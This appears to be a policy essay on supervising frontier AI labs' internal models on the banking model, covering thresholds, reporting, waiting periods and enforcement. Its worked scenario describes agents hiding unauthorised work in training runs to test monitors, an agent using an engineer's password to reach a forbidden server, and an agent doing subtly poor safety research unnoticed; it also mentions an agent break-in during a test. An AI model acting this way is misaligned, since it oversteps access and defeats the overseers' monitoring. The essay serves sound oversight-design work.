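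The speed of AI development makes supervision harder. Mehta notes that AI capabilities move in cycles of weeks to quarters, while credit cycles take years. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent seven months preparing a memorandum that they never delivered. A lab may replace its best internal model more than once in that time.

The two industries also differ in what a firm gains by understating risk. A bank saves a known amount of capital, so regulators can calculate a penalty that would cancel the saving. A lab gains time, and the value of a month's lead over a competitor is hard to calculate. In a speech about financial innovation, the head of the OCC (2024) said that competitive pressure tends to overwhelm any objective sense of when growth should slow. Labs probably feel this pressure at least as strongly. A bank's lenders and trading partners can also charge it more when they think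 it has become riskier, but Mehta finds no equivalent market signal for labs.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that an industry-funded body could close some of the gap in expertise, because labs pay market salaries while government agencies depend on annual budgets. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, thinks public agencies can attract some talented people by offering a public mission and real authority. That may be enough to staff a few small teams, but not to match a lab's whole research department.

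### The case for bank-style supervision

Wills argues that governments don't yet know which AI risks are real or which rules would reduce them. Detailed rules written now may quickly go out of date or hold back useful work, but governments that wait for proof of danger may act too late. Supervisors can start by gathering information and spreading good safety practices from one lab to another. If they later find a serious risk, they can delay a deployment, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. To give them this power, the law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision.

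This argument is strongest for internally deployed models. Supervisors could learn about unannounced advances and see how a lab used AI in its own work, without waiting for a release or an accident. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that officials' discretion is itself dangerous. He would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal is important enough to justify that danger, and supervision could succeed. Labs' internal use of AI fits the first two conditions fairly well. The third is the most doubtful, since bank supervisors reduced risk on average but still missed or tolerated some of the worst cases.

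Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the Wharton School, made a more direct case for the bank model in the *Wall Street Journal* in May. *Experts Everywhere*, a blog post hostile to their proposal, quotes its main points. They see bank supervision as the best framework for overseeing the most advanced labs. They argue that banks are too complex for legislated rules alone, too important to leave to the market and too changeable to approve only once. They also value the confidentiality of supervision, because banks tell supervisors things they could never safely publish. The argument against one-time approval is the best part of the analogy, because it applies even more clearly to an internal agent than to a bank.

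The AI supervisor that Conti-Brown and Werbach propose could charge fees to the industry. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily political pressure. In banking, such protection has had limits because examiners take their priorities from their agency's leaders. Conti-Brown and Werbach don't treat banking as a complete guide, and their earlier series in Werbach's newsletter, *The Road to Accountable AI*, covered the "lessons (and anti-lessons)" of bank supervision.

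### Objections and replies

*Experts Everywhere* rejects the proposal partly because examiners failed to prevent the 2023 failures of banks that had borrowed for short periods and lent for long ones. It also argues that the US government cannot protect AI secrets from Chinese spies or from leaks by its own employees. This second objection seems more serious, because a supervisor with access to five labs would be a very attractive target. Examining models only on the labs' own computers would reduce the danger but not remove it.

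Wills concedes that supervisors may become too deferential to companies that know more and pay more. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* quotes possible remedies he has collected from other industries, including rotating examiners, imposing cooling-off periods, examining the same issue at several companies at once, dividing responsibility between agencies and appointing a devil's advocate. Some would work less well in AI. If examiners rotated among five fierce competitors, for example, each lab would worry about them carrying what they had learned at one lab to the next. The essay argues that companies can evade any form of regulation and that supervisors are best placed to notice, but it accepts that supervision tends to make regulatory capture worse.

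Supervision could also protect the leading labs from competition. Webster (2026), in *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma*, thinks the plan by AI's creators to have Washington write rules for their labs benefits the front-runners. Mehta explains that large labs can afford to comply with expensive rules and small ones can't, so he proposes requirements that rise with a developer's capabilities and importance. That would spare most start-ups, but a company about to cross the threshold would still face a large new cost that its established rivals had already paid.

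The most direct objection to the comparison with banks is that nobody has agreed what a safe lab looks like. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, remarks that no basic textbook on AI policy exists. Even bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance in April, and they promised to ask for information on AI governance but gave no timeline, according to RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026). Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, writes that regulators have signalled that AI is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. Mehta acknowledges that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could look rigorous and so give false assurance.

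Supporters reply that the lack of a standard favours supervision over fixed rules, because supervisors can learn as they go. History offers some support for this. American bank supervision dates from the Civil War, about 130 years before regulators began to use VaR to set capital requirements, so supervisors did not wait for an agreed measure of risk. But without a standard, examiners have more trouble proving that a company must change, and companies have more trouble telling a reasonable demand from an arbitrary one. According to American Affairs, the large banks' trade association already complains that supervision has become "operational control" of its members.

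Mehta also considers a worse possibility, that the government itself misuses the system. Officials could use safety reports to spy on labs' capabilities, demand hidden access to models or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. He suggests legal limits on the use of the data, court review, and supervisory powers that expire unless legislators renew them. The danger would remain without a supervisor, because American officials already act at their own discretion. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 by imposing export controls after its release, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

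## How could supervision of internal models be designed?

A legislator designing supervision of internal models has to decide which companies to cover, what they must report, what has to happen before staff use a new model, who does the checking, and what officials can do about a bad result. Most proposals address only one or two of these choices. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, addresses nearly all of them, though it leaves many details to the future regulator.

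### Which companies and models to cover

A law that covers each model above some threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training, works badly inside a lab because it can miss the model that staff rely on. Suppose a lab trains a large model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 0.3 × 10²⁶. The smaller model may be almost as good at research and much cheaper to run, so the lab gives it most of the work. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover only the large model.

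The alternative is to cover whole companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued for this "entity-based" approach, in which the law applies to a developer because of its size or spending, and officials look at how it manages risk across all its models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026) adds the technical reason that a review of the model alone misses part of the danger, because what a frontier system can do also depends on the software around the model and the computing available to run it.

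Spending is also a crude test. A company might spend heavily on hundreds of models that recommend videos, none of which could do AI research. Another might build a dangerous agent cheaply by modifying someone else's published model. A lab could also move its research into a subsidiary, so the law would have to count related companies' spending together.

Americans for Responsible Innovation combines the two ideas in its blueprint. The law would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. For these developers, "deployment" would include internal use. Requiring both conditions would exempt the video company and most start-ups, but neither counts the computing a lab uses to run its agents. A company could stop training, spend its money on running many more copies of its best agent,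 and no longer be covered a year later. The group wants the regulator to review the computing threshold regularly and eventually to define frontier models by what they can do.

For internal models, it seems best to bring the company under supervision first and then set its duties according to what each deployment can do. Officials would then have authority over a model before they knew it existed, which matters because often only the company knows about it.

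### What labs would report

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that labs should disclose about internal models into four categories. Each carries some risk for the lab.

| Category | Examples | Main risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; relation to the lab's public models; share of internal computing that runs internal models | Competitors learn of a new model or a change of strategy, and speed up |
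| Usage | Tasks the models do; how long they work without a person steering them | Competitors copy the lab's methods |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; attempts to fool them | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; number of employees with access; planned responses to bad behaviour | The lab avoids looking hard at its own practices, so that it has nothing bad to report |

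The researchers think labs can avoid most of these harms by publishing short summaries and sending the details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, a lab could tell a regulator immediately about a new family of models and tell the public a little later. They admit that confidentiality doesn't help if the lab is worried that the regulator itself will dislike what it reads. Publication can also backfire, because a lab with weak rules can point to a competitor whose rules are even weaker.

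Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions for labs that can't report everything. Which bad behaviours does the lab monitor for, and how will it respond to them? How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones? What safeguards does it have? What proportion of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

These questions take fairly little effort to answer, so they are a sensible start for voluntary reports. A supervisor would also want to know two things the short list leaves out: how long agents work without human direction and how many employees can use them. These largely determine how much harm an agent or a thief could do before anyone noticed. An examiner with access to the lab's logs could also check the answers, which readers of a voluntary report can't do.

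### Reports on AI that builds AI

Some proposals focus on the use of internal models for AI research. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The group's August blueprint sets out how such a rule could work.

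Americans for Responsible Innovation singles out AI research for three reasons. Faster research could speed up every other danger and move faster than the regulator's timetable. Human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so reporting gets harder to set up later. And experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will cause runaway progress or stall, while companies with a reason to keep it private hold most of the evidence.

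Labs would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. Publicly traded American companies already report to investors on a similar schedule. The public would see only summaries of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight.

The rule on changes between reports would matter a great deal at the current pace of automation. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If the share grew at a constant rate, it rose about sevenfold every three months, so a quarterly report could be badly out of date before the next one arrived.

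Supervisors would rely mainly on measures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing that goes to autonomous work and the share of agents' output that a person reviews. The share reviewed affects the chance of catching a serious flaw. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes to a lab's training code in a quarter, and ten contain a serious hidden flaw. If experts review a random 5% of the changes and recognise every flaw they see, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If they review 20%, the chance is about 89%.

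A lab could raise its review rate with little effort by having one engineer approve 400 changes in an eight-hour day, leaving 72 seconds for each. The blueprint tries to prevent this with a test of meaningful oversight. Supervisors of AI agents must have enough time and information to assess the work, must be able to step in before it goes into use, and must sometimes do so. The share of autonomous work is easier to distort. A lab could have someone click "continue" once an hour and call the work assisted, so the regulator would have to define autonomy carefully.

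Definitions are a weak point of most proposals. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised one federal framework for relying on measurements that don't exist yet. Experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control or AI that improves itself, and under that framework a government centre would develop the methods later with the firms it would be measuring. The institute also points to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

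This is a good argument against attaching large penalties to vague terms, but a weaker one against collecting information. Officials can learn a lot from review rates and computing logs before anyone agrees on how to measure loss of control. Labs accept the case for collecting information, at least in general terms. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs of AI speeding up its own development and says that effective governance requires visibility.

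### What happens before staff use a model

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate for more examination of models before labs deploy them, whether internally or externally. Legislators could arrange this in at least four ways.

The lightest form of supervision is notice. The lab tells officials that it is about to use a new model, describes the tools and safeguards, and goes ahead. Notice takes little effort and lets officials know which models exist, but it depends on someone reading the file and asking questions. JPMorgan told its supervisors about its new risk model, and they did nothing about it. A lab could also hide an important change among hundreds of trivial ones.

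Under an approval system, staff can't use a new model until officials agree, which gives the supervisor the most power but also creates the longest queue. A lab could seek approval for a model with a modest set of tools and add the dangerous ones later, so officials would also have to approve changes in permissions. An AI regulator could let staff use a new model under standard restrictions and lift them after an inspection, much as the European Central Bank now does with changed credit models.

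A fixed waiting period needs less judgement from officials. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that labs wait 10 days before staff can use a version of a model for anything other than safety testing. The wait could rise to 90 days as models develop faults that take longer to find. The lab first sends an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. The auditor can later check that the model in use is the same version, without holding a copy of it.

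The wait would apply to a new family of models as soon as any version was above a minimum level of ability and substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a harmful model already causing damage. Labs could keep training during the wait. Wang decided against stopping training too, because labs would then submit fewer versions for testing, and research ideas would pile up and later produce a sudden jump in capability.

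Ten days is short by current standards. The blogger miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that, under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. Ten calendar days contain at most eight business days. METR had GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation. Ten days is still much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic set aside for Mythos Preview.

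A lab could observe the waiting period but test very little, so the law would also have to specify what testing is required. Staff might label ordinary research as safety testing. A fingerprint identifies only a model's weights, so giving an old model internet access and the power to start training runs would not trigger a new waiting period. The waiting period also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a test.

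Brinton proposes a simpler rule, that only released models may do AI research. Customers and independent researchers could then study every model used to build the next one. The rule would also remove a problem with delaying releases. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a release unless the lab also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the lab can keep improving its models with tools that nobody outside has seen.

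A lab could, however, satisfy the rule by selling access to one friendly customer, or to everyone at an absurdly high price. If the law prevented that, the lab would have a strong incentive to release a model it would otherwise have held back as too dangerous. The released version might also have filters that the internal version lacks. Wang mentions a related proposal, also from the AI Futures Project, that avoids the pressure to release by setting a minimum age for models instead. Labs could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A model that finished training in January could be used from October.

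None of these rules protects a model from theft while it waits. METR argued in January 2025 that even storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable security risk, and wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it. A supervisor could require stronger security based on such a forecast, before the weights exist.

### Who would supervise

A public agency is the obvious supervisor, but legislators could also choose an industry body or license private evaluators. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the usual model for an industry body. American brokerage firms pay for it, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

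| | Public agency | Industry body under public oversight | Licensed private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Can demand documents, restrict use and go to court | Can write rules and discipline members, subject to a public agency | Can inspect and report, but officials have to act on the findings |
| Pay | Government scales, unless legislators make an exception | Close to the industry's, from members' fees | Market rates, from labs' fees |
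| Main threat to independence | Political pressure | The firms that pay for it | The wish to be hired again |
| Security | One large target, with help from government security services | One large target | Several smaller targets, with uneven defences |

FINRA's design may depend on having thousands of members. If one broker dislikes a rule, the others can outvote it, and FINRA hardly needs its fees. An AI body might have only five members, each paying about a fifth of the budget and together employing most of the people qualified to work for the body. It could probably hire good staff, but would find it hard to stand up to any of the five.

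Private evaluators already exist, but Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the market too immature to rely on. Under its plan, government examiners would do all the work at first. Once officials certified that there were enough competent private evaluators, each lab would choose one to examine it alongside the government. Later, the lab would choose one evaluator for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. A marked difference between their assessments would prompt a review, making it harder for a lab to benefit from choosing a lenient evaluator.

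Labs would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the evaluators. Evaluators and government teams would have to rotate, and no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its revenue from a single lab. The small number of labs limits how strict this cap can be. With a 25% cap, an evaluator with no other business would need at least four frontier labs as clients, and would know the secrets of nearly the whole industry.

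The group would also let private evaluators judge whether a lab followed its own safety framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework was good enough. This would prevent a lab from passing an audit by keeping weak promises. It seems right to let private evaluators do much of the testing but give a public agency the final decision, because only the agency can make a lab change anything.

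Such an agency would need money for staff and testing. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. By comparison, 120 examiners at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $60 million a year. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of AI analysis. Testing on that scale every month at each of five labs would add $24 million a year.

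### What follows a bad finding

Like a bank supervisor, an AI supervisor could start with a written demand to correct a fault by a set date. If the lab missed the date or the fault was serious, the supervisor could restrict how staff used the model, and then suspend its use. The supervisor should face deadlines too, so that it doesn't delay as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

Restrictions have an advantage over fines because legislators don't have to guess how large a fine would hurt a company with billions to spend. A lab that can't run its agent unattended loses a lot of research time if it depends heavily on the agent, and little if it barely uses it. However, officials may hesitate to impose severe restrictions.

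Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving senior officials emergency power to halt a model's development, internal use or release. Officials would need substantial evidence that severe harm was occurring or imminent. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the court took too long. The losing side could appeal the court's decision.

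That standard is suitably high for stopping a whole research programme, but it would be hard to meet for the slow harms that make internal models worrying. If an agent might be doing slightly worse safety research, for example, nobody could show that disaster was imminent. The group expects the ordinary rules to handle such cases. Each lab would have to state in its safety framework when it would stop developing or using a model, and would pause if it disagreed with the regulator about whether a safeguard was adequate. Pausing during every dispute would give examiners a lot of leverage, so labs would need a quick way to appeal to people who understood the technology.

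The supervisor also has to avoid punishing labs for candour. Under the blueprint, labs would face penalties for knowingly false statements but not merely for truthful disclosures, and they would be protected if they corrected their own filing errors in good faith. An incident report or a whistleblower's complaint could also trigger an extra examination, so officials would not depend entirely on the labs' filings.

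### Nine months under one design

The Californian company from the earlier example finished training a model in January, used it as a research agent from February to October, and never released it. Suppose a public agency supervises the company under a mix of these proposals. The company files a fingerprint of each new version and waits 28 days, about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code. It starts under standard restrictions, which examiners lift as the company shows that its safeguards work. It reports every quarter and after material changes, and its monitors must run during tests as well as ordinary work.

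The company files the model with officials on January 31, before anyone depends on it, and tests it throughout February. On March 1 staff start to use it for research. The model has no internet access, and a person checks every change to code. Later that month, outside testers plant 250 attacks to test the company's claim that its monitor catches 99% of attacks. The monitor misses two, which fits the claim, so the examiners let staff review a sample of the changes instead of every one.

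In April the company trains the agent further on its private code. The new version has a new fingerprint and has to wait 28 days, but staff can keep using the old one. In May the company wants the agent to start training runs by itself. The weights don't change, so there is no new waiting period, but the examiners have to agree to the wider permission. The testers plant another 250 attacks, in which agents hide unauthorised work inside a training run. This time the monitor misses 20, where two or three would be expected if it met the claim.

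The examiners refuse, and a person has to approve each training run. The company appeals, arguing that real agents would not behave like the planted ones. The restriction stays in place during the appeal, and ten days later a technical panel sides with the examiners. In June the company also asks to let several versions of the agent work together. The examiners treat this and the May request as one change, because both give the agents more freedom over training. By the end of June the company has repaired its monitor, which now misses 26 of 2,500 attacks. The agents start launching training runs in July.

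In August an agent uses an engineer's password to reach a server it should not have access to. The agent harms nobody outside the company, so a court would probably not uphold an emergency order. Instead, the examiners restore the March restrictions for two weeks while staff find out how the agent got the password. The company files its next model at the start of October, so the waiting period has ended by the time staff switch to it in November.

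The company loses a month of use in February, waits about two months to automate training runs, and has two slower weeks in August. In return, officials discover that a monitor is weak before the agents control any training runs. They might still miss an agent that did subtly poor safety research for nine months, because no planted attack resembled that behavior and the logs would show nothing unusual.

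### Delay, foreign competition, leaks and cost

How much work a lab loses during a waiting period depends on how much better the new model is, because researchers can keep using the old one. If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 28-day wait loses about three days of work at the old pace. If it doubles the speed of research, the same wait loses 28 days. The loss is therefore small while models improve gradually and large when a new model is much better than the last. Testing matters most in that second case, and companies will also press hardest for exemptions then.

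The same calculation helps answer the objection that foreign labs would catch up. A 90-day wait would set an American lab back nine days if the new model were 10% better for research, and the full 90 days if it were twice as good. The lab would lose time again with every new model. A country with a three-month lead might accept losing nine days but would probably refuse to lose 90. OpenAI expects AI that speeds up its own development to increase competitive pressure among nations as well as companies. An agreement between governments would make long waits much easier to sustain, but a wait of a few weeks seems acceptable without one. A foreign rival could also gain far more by stealing a badly protected model than from a month's delay.

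Leaks are a more serious objection to detailed reporting. A spy who obtained quarterly filings from every frontier lab could learn which lab was ahead and how it had got there. Charnock and colleagues add that news of one lab moving its computing towards internal use could push others to do the same. Legislators can reduce the danger by collecting less information. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about a model, and examiners can read logs at the lab without taking copies. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also exempt trade secrets in the filings from freedom of information requests, which would stop competitors from obtaining them that way but would not protect them from hackers.

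The direct cost looks small for companies of this size. Charnock and colleagues have not estimated it, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a lab lists its internal models and sets up its reporting. A badly designed rule that stayed in force for years would cost more. Under the blueprint, supervision would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Because nine years is a long time in AI, the reviews that the group plans before then would need to begin early.
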